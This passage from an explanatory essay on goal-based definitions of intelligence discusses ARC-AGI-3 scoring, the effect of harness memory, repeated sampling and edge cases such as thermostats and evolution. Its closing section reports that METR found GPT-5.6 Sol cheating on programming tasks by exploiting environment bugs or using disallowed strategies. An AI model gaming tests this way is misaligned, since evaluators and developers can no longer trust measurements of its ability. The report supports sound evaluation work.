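where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the human baseline. Ten people try each game for the first time, and the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who complete the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent for the level. One that needs five times as many scores 4 percent, and the harness stops it at that point. An agent gets slightly more than full marks for being faster than people, up to a cap.

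Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an agent that completes only the first level, at human speed, scores 1/15, or 6.7 percent. The final score is the average over all games.

Squaring the ratio penalises brute force, because an agent that tries everything needs many more actions than one that works out the rules. The designers also tested the games with random play and aimed to exclude levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, though they let the first levels be easier. Wide search still did relatively well in a preview contest in 2025. The winning agent, which scored 12.58 percent, used a network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and explored as much as it could to improve its chance of finding a solution.

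Language models did badly at first. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best score in the March results was 0.37 percent. In the foundation's revised figures from April, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5 percent. An agent could score 0.5 percent by completing the first level of about four of the 55 test games at human speed, and no other levels. Scores then rose very quickly.

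| Model | Date in 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider's own | 99.9% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels when run with the provider's harness, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. The foundation had expected AI agents to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could complete the games.

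Astra's notes also suggest that it works with a model of each game. It wrote down objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In a separate trial where it could run code, it built search programs for individual games. For a maze with moving guards, it also wrote a program to check whether its predictions matched what it saw. Searching, trying and adjusting in this way is very different from blind repetition.

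However, Astra's score does not reflect how much computing it used. ARC-AGI-3 does not penalize thinking, so an agent can consider thousands of moves before making one. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $18,800, or some $340 per game, while the human players received about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they completed. An agent that needs few actions may still need a lot of computing, as Korf's program did on the cube.

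Training on similar games may explain part of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to it. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

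### Why one model has two scores

Astra's two scores differ mainly because the two harnesses keep different information. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much memory affects a model's performance. In the official tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose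 from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but the foundation's own tests of Astra support it. With the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning setting at "none". That is 34 points higher than its best score with the standard harness, achieved at maximum reasoning, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

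Another odd result is that Astra scored 35.2 percent on the standard harness with the reasoning setting at "none" but only 17.5 percent at "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. One guess is that a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

Some harnesses add more than memory. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in one game but left it at 0 in another. When a harness contains a strategy for particular games, the score mostly reflects how well its designers understood those games. The provider's harness for Astra is different because its memory features serve many other tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet made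 the same distinction in reply to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the test but accepted general settings open to all users, provided that everyone reports the settings and costs.

The right score for Astra depends on what somebody wants to know. If an agent is anything that takes actions, its memory is part of it, and the two scores belong to two different agents that use the same model. The 99.9 percent better shows how an agent performs with the memory its makers designed for it. The 62.7 percent is better for comparing models from different companies, and it also partly measures how well a model decides what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

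Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8, and TNW admits that its own coverage did too. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8. Sol's 38.3 percent also isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, because Sol's score comes from the public games, which are easier than those used for the official scores.

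### Agents stuck in loops

More memory doesn't always prevent repetition. In 2025 an independent developer let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game *Pokémon Blue*, which takes many thousands of actions. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once the record of the game grew well beyond 100,000 *tokens*, the pieces of words that language models process. Google calls this observation anecdotal, and it comes from one agent in one game.

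The report also says that if a false statement about the game got into the agent's list of goals or its summary of past events, the agent could spend a very long time pursuing something impossible. Its later attempts made sense given what it believed, but they still count as blind repetition because its record already contained evidence against the belief.

GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't see the reasoning behind its earlier moves, while Gemini had a long record and made poor use of it. Summaries can help with both problems, since they shorten the record and keep the conclusions. But a wrong conclusion can stay in a summary after the observations that would have corrected it are dropped, as seems to have happened with Gemini's goals.

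A log of repeated actions is therefore not enough to determine why an agent is stuck. Researchers can test each possible cause separately by restoring the missing reasoning, shortening the record or correcting a false note, and checking whether the agent then tries something different. OpenAI ran a similar test with Sol, but it changed two settings and reported their combined effect.

### Many tries and a checker

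An agent with no memory of its failures can still succeed by trying again, as long as its attempts differ. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. If a reliable checker can pick out a right answer, only one of the attempts has to be right.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated tries help. They used a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. The model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one try each. With 250 tries each, it fixed 56 percent at least once, while the best system at the time fixed 43 percent with a single try.

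This is a large gain, but much smaller than the formula for independent tries would give if all the faults were equally hard. With a 15.9 percent chance on every try, 27 tries would give a 99 percent chance of success. The actual success rate was only 56 percent after 250 tries because some faults are easy for the model, while for others its chance on each try is tiny or zero.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance that every try fails shrinks much more slowly on average over many problems than it does for any single problem, because the very hard problems come to dominate the average. After 100 tries, a problem with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 63 percent chance of being solved, while one with a 0.01 percent chance per try has only a 1 percent chance of being solved.

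The gains also depend on how answers are checked. For mathematical word problems, Brown and colleagues found that 10,000 tries almost always included a right answer. But when they chose an answer without an automatic check, either by taking the most common one or by using another model to score the answers, the results stopped improving after a few hundred tries.

A checker's mistakes also limit what repetition can achieve, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 2 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 198 wrong ones, so the first answer it accepts is right only about a third of the time, however many tries the model is allowed.

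Repeated sampling can also show which solutions a model is able to find. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training that rewarded right answers. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models solved more problems with many tries. The training mostly seems to have made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach by luck. This doesn't seem to be a general limit, since Qwen2.5-3B learned to solve most of the three-turn scrambles of the 2×2×2 cube after copying another solver.

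Sampling of this kind is closer to random search than to trial and adjustment, because no try uses the result of an earlier one. It does far better than pure chance because training has made the model more likely to produce plausible answers, which works like a heuristic. It also requires a problem that the agent can restart for each try. A programmer can test 250 repairs on 250 copies of the same software, but in ARC-AGI-3 every failed attempt adds to the agent's action count.

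## What the definition includes and excludes

The AI agents in these tests had goals because the testers gave them some. Other cases are harder to classify. The definition seems to include some things that few people would call intelligent and to exclude some people whom almost everyone would.

### Thermostats

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Suppose that keeping the room comfortable for a day means having the heating correctly on or off in each of 24 hours. A working thermostat makes this far more likely than chance would. It succeeds almost every day, while tossing a coin every hour would succeed on about one day in 17 million.

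A comfortable room is the thermostat's own goal if it is useful to treat it that way, according to the test that Sutton took from Dennett. The answer differs for the two observers in Sutton's *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020). Someone who lives in the house does best to assume that the thermostat is trying to keep the temperature steady, which correctly predicts that the heating will come on after a window opens. A technician repairing the thermostat does better to think about the sensor and the switch.

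Observers can compare the predictions they make by attributing goals, so these attributions aren't just a matter of taste. For example, saying that a stone wants to lie still doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its weight.

Even if the thermostat has a goal, an engineer found its strategy, and the thermostat can't change it. If an electrician connects it to a cooling unit by mistake, the thermostat will keep the unit running as the room gets colder. A device that detected the temperature moving the wrong way and tried the opposite setting would have found a strategy, though a very simple one. An ordinary thermostat counts as intelligent only on the loose reading, where an agent can have a strategy without having found it.

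Defenders of the loose reading can answer that intelligence comes in degrees and has to start somewhere. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dispute about cognition. One view is that feedback control is already rudimentary cognition. Another is that cognition begins only above some threshold, such as having a nervous system or manipulating symbols, and that a definition covering everything that responds to its surroundings makes the concept trivial. That objection is weaker against a definition that also measures how intelligent something is, since a thermostat would score very low on any test with more than one kind of problem.

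### Reacting and choosing

*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) distinguishes living things from gases, liquids and crystals, which only react to physical laws. Living things can choose among alternative paths to a goal, and they check for and correct errors on the way. A crystallising mineral may have only one path from disorder to order, so it has no alternatives to choose from.

Hochberg describes intelligence more broadly than the goal-based definition does, as resolving uncertainty to produce a result. He credits even a forming crystal with a minimal "physical intelligence" because it turns a disorderly arrangement into an orderly one. The goal-based definition excludes a crystal with only one path open to it, because it has no strategy to find.

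The line between intelligence and blind repetition is harder to draw for a thermostat, which corrects errors but only in one way. It is also hard to draw for the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a giant single cell that grows as a network of tubes. In a maze, it ends up connecting pieces of food by a short route. Solé and colleagues model the network as an electrical circuit. If two equally wide tubes connect two pieces of food and one is twice as long as the other, two thirds of the flow goes through the shorter tube. Tubes with more flow grow stronger, so the shorter tube then carries an even larger share.

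Each part of the mould reacts only to local conditions, but the whole organism ends up using the better of two paths. The route results from the mould's growth together with the walls an experimenter built, and Solé and colleagues point out that the mould doesn't compute it internally in any representational sense. Still, the mould did not have the route beforehand, and no experimenter told it which way to grow. Whether it reacts or chooses seems to depend on the level of description, as it does for a computer program.

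Hochberg also divides the work of intelligence into *solving*, which settles the uncertainty at one step, and *planning*, which selects and orders the steps. His general formula is

intelligence = *U* × (*α* + *βA*).

*U* is the share of the available useful information that the agent gains along its path, *A* is how close the path comes to the best possible plan, and *α* and *β* are positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a step-by-step solver has a *U* of 0.8 and an *A* of 0.2, while a planner has a *U* of 0.5 and an *A* of 1. If *β* is 0.1, the solver scores 0.74 and the planner scores 0.5. If *β* is 0.9, the solver scores 0.22 and the planner still scores 0.5. The ranking therefore depends on the weight given to planning, and the theory has no rule for setting it. Hochberg acknowledges that arbitrary weights are a problem for any definition with several components.

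### Evolution by natural selection

Hochberg counts natural selection as a form of intelligence because it reduces uncertainty and increases information. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists it as the first of four forms of intelligence that have appeared in nature. The other three are those of individuals, societies and science. All four learn useful regularities from the world. Natural selection stores them in DNA, individuals in their brains, societies in natural languages, and science in mathematical abstractions.

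Evolution meets one part of the definition better than a thermostat does, because nobody supplied its solutions. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) argues that variation and selection are the natural method when an agent can't know in advance which alternative will turn out best. This is Campbell's blind variation, which can do much better than chance.

Suppose a bacterium needs two mutations to survive a full dose of an antibiotic, and each occurs in one of every 100 million cell divisions. Getting both in the same division would take about 10¹⁶ divisions. But if the first mutation alone lets a cell survive a weak dose, that cell's descendants take over, and the second mutation needs only about another 100 million divisions among them. The total is about 200 million divisions, a search efficiency of 7.7.

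The definition's weak point is that it requires a goal. Survival and reproduction explain which organisms remain, but nobody set them as goals. OpenEvo's *Goals, Behaviors, and Outcomes* warns that people intuitively think of complex systems as agents, which sometimes helps them and sometimes misleads them.

Sutton's test shows when it helps to treat evolution as having a goal. A doctor who expects bacteria to "look for" a way round an antibiotic will correctly predict resistance. But someone who thinks evolution aims at the good of the species will be puzzled by forests. Trees use a lot of energy growing tall trunks to avoid being shaded by their neighbours, although they would all get the same light if they all stayed short. Evolution therefore fits the definition when an observer can name a particular outcome that selection favours, such as surviving a drug, but not as a single agent with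 one overall purpose.

### Systems that do one thing

If pursuing one goal well is enough for intelligence, a chess engine counts as highly intelligent, because it searches for moves that nobody stored in it. Many people resist this conclusion because they expect an intelligent being to be versatile.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) helps to specify what the engine lacks. It lists five *executive functions*, the abilities that regulate thought and action in pursuit of a goal:

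- setting goals and keeping to them
- planning
- holding back habitual responses
- switching between tasks or ways of thinking
- resolving conflicts between goals or responses

It describes planning as building and pruning a kind of decision tree, which is close to what a chess engine does. But the engine can't switch to another task, and its programmers chose its only goal.

Legg and Hutter require an intelligent agent to achieve a wide range of goals, which excludes the chess engine. This changes the question from how good an agent is at finding strategies to how many kinds of strategy it can find. Both questions are reasonable, and most arguments about narrow systems disappear if people specify the range of goals they mean, for example by calling the engine "intelligent at chess" instead of just "intelligent", which is misleading.

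Hochberg uses the term *intelligence niche* for the environments, abilities and goals that matter to a particular system. He thinks comparing the intelligence of species is largely meaningless without considering their niches. For example, a bat catches moths in the dark and a squirrel finds its buried nuts, and neither would gain much from the other's skill.

### Understanding for its own sake

Suppose a retired teacher works out why no series of turns can twist a single corner of a Rubik's cube, then never tells anybody or picks up a cube again. She has understood something difficult, but it isn't obvious which goal she has made more likely.

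One defence is that her goal was to understand. She tried small cases, noticed patterns and discarded arguments that failed, all of which made understanding more likely. This is plausible for her, but any activity can be described as achieving the goal of doing it, so the description should also predict something. If she rejects a proof because of a gap that nobody else would notice, "she wants to understand" explains her behaviour better than "she wants to pass the time".

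Another defence relies on the word "can", since her new knowledge would help with goals she doesn't currently have. If a grandchild brought her a cube with a twisted corner, she would know at once to take the corner out. Hochberg similarly speculates that dead ends and experiments leave behind information that people can use for other purposes, including games and art.

Neither defence fully accounts for someone who suddenly sees an answer on a walk without having looked for it. Most people would call this a moment of intelligence even if the insight is never useful. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, this person has improved her predictions without steering towards anything. The goal-based definition is narrower than ordinary usage because it values understanding for what an agent could do with it.

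### People who don't try

*Raven's Progressive Matrices* is an intelligence test in which people complete patterns. If a bored child ticks boxes at random on a similar test with 40 patterns and eight possible answers to each, she will get about five right, even if she could have solved 35.

A capable child who ticks boxes at random on a test still counts as intelligent under this definition, because it concerns the strategies she can find, while her score shows only what she did. She may have been pursuing a different goal very effectively, such as finishing quickly so she could get back to the playground.

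"She could have done it" is an easy excuse for any failure, but a tester can check it by giving the child a reason to care, such as a prize, and testing her again. If her score rises to 35, the first result measured her interest. If it stays near five under every condition tried, the claim that she has hidden ability loses its support.

Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent receives, so unused ability does not raise the agent's score. A brilliant agent that never acted would score the same as any other agent that never acted.

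### Good strategies and bad luck

Hochberg distinguishes a good strategy from a good result by comparing a smart method that gives a wrong answer with a dumb method that gives the right one. On a multiple-choice test, the dumb method would get full marks, but an examiner who cares mostly about the working would be more impressed by the smart one.

Results are important evidence of intelligence. The AI researcher Pei Wang's definition focuses on how systems work with too little knowledge and too few resources. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, proposes giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because people judge animals and human experts this way.

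With enough attempts, judging by results and judging by strategy usually lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a backgammon player has a 60 percent chance of beating her rival in each game. Her chance of losing is 40 percent in a single game, but about 25 percent over a best-of-11 match and only about 2 percent over a best-of-101 match. A general who fights one decisive battle leaves historians with only one result, so they have to examine his plan.

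Whether a strategy makes a goal more likely also depends on which facts are used to judge it. Suppose a doctor prescribes the best-supported treatment to a patient with an allergy that no test could have revealed. The treatment raised the chance of recovery given the available evidence, but lowered it given everything about the patient's body. The definition is more useful if it goes by the evidence, as the earlier account of blind repetition does. Otherwise, the doctor would have had to know about the undetectable allergy to choose intelligently.

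### Strength, bodies and tools

Physical strength also raises the chance of success, but the definition does not count it as intelligence. Suppose a strong man has a 90 percent chance of twisting the lid off a jar, and a weaker man has a 20 percent chance. The weaker man holds the lid under hot water first, which raises his chance to 70 percent. The strong man is still more likely to succeed, but the weaker man shows more intelligence here because he found a strategy that added 50 percentage points, while the strong man only used his hands.

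Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rephrased Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of *cognitive* tasks. He explained that the word "cognitive" rules out the naive reading in which a stronger agent is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem differently, he noted, by treating the agent's body as part of its environment. The agent only sends instructions to the body, so a fair comparison of two agents would give them the same body.

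The word "cognitive" clearly covers planning, holding back a habit and switching between ways of thinking, but not grip strength. Tools are harder to classify, because a calculator or a notebook does work that a brain could also do.

Hochberg calls such aids *proxies*, a term that also covers other people and culture. In his formula, a proxy improves performance but also makes the goal less difficult, so success counts for less:

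score = *C* / (*hP* + *Q*) × *I* / *Q*.

Here *C* is the complexity of the goal, *Q* the agent's expected ability, *hP* the help from the proxy and *I* the agent's performance. Suppose a student with an ability of 2 faces a goal with a complexity of 12 and performs at 0.5. Her score without help is 12/2 × 0.5/2 = 1.5. If she uses a calculator with an *hP* of 1, the first factor drops from 6 to 12/3 = 4, and her performance has to rise above 0.75 before her score improves. There is no standard way to measure *hP*, but the formula reflects the common judgement that a student with a calculator ought to do better than one without.

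Ngo's reader also objected that defining intelligence by outcomes makes it beneficial by definition. Suppose in every environment a simple reasoner chooses an action worth 10. A more sophisticated reasoner notices one further consideration and chooses an action worth −10, and the most sophisticated notices another and chooses an action worth 20. Judged by outcomes, the second reasoner is the least intelligent, although it thinks more carefully than the first. Ngo accepted this consequence because he thought it would arise only if the set of environments was oddly chosen or a change really did make the agent's thinking worse. But he agreed that a definition based on processes such as planning and abstraction would be more useful.

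### Any goal, with or without consciousness

A poisoner and a doctor may use the same knowledge of chemistry with equal skill. Under this definition they show equal intelligence, because all that matters is how well a strategy serves its goal. A person who devotes great ingenuity to a worthless or cruel goal does lack something, but "wisdom" and "decency" are better words for it than "intelligence". If "intelligence" included those qualities, it would be harder to say that a criminal is clever.

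We can still use the definition to criticise choices. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) mentions *hyperbolic discounting*, people's systematic preference for small rewards now over larger ones later. A woman who wants a comfortable retirement but keeps spending her savings has a bad strategy for that goal. If she really prefers the money now, the definition gives no reason to object.

The goal-based definition also applies regardless of where a goal comes from. According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, people's goals develop out of biological drives, social pressures and earlier goals, while designers specify the goals of current AI systems. Whether general intelligence requires an agent to generate its own goals is one of the most contested questions in the field. The definition doesn't require this, but most strategies do involve choosing intermediate goals. For example,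 a Rubik's Cube solver who decides to finish the white cross first has set her own intermediate goal.

The definition doesn't require consciousness either. It mentions only strategies, chances and outcomes, so it applies to a chess engine whether or not the engine experiences anything. A machine without emotions would also meet the definition if it ranked its options well. One objection is that emotion helps people form preferences and choose among their options, as the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in 1994. If he is right, a person without emotions would often choose badly, but that would show only how human intelligence works.

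### Unintended strategies

The definition allows unintended strategies, so whoever sets the goal has to include the rules in it. For example, somebody who can't solve a Rubik's cube can lever it apart with a screwdriver and put the pieces back in the right places. This is an excellent strategy if the goal is a cube with a single colour on each face, and for a beginner it is much better than turning the faces. But it fails if the goal is to restore the cube by turning its faces.

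A test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can affect a measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR does this by giving the model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A task's length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

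In its June report on Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
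|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR believed Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, judging from other test scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

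Sol's cheating counts as a successful strategy under the definition if its goal was to get a passing score by any means, but not if its goal was to complete the tasks within the rules. Even under the first goal, 270 hours doesn't measure the length of the problems that Sol can solve. If a task takes a person ten hours to do properly and one hour to cheat on, a model that cheats gets credit for a ten-hour task after solving a one-hour problem.

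Counting every cheating run as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated may have been able to do the task properly. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might change Sol's score without changing its ability.
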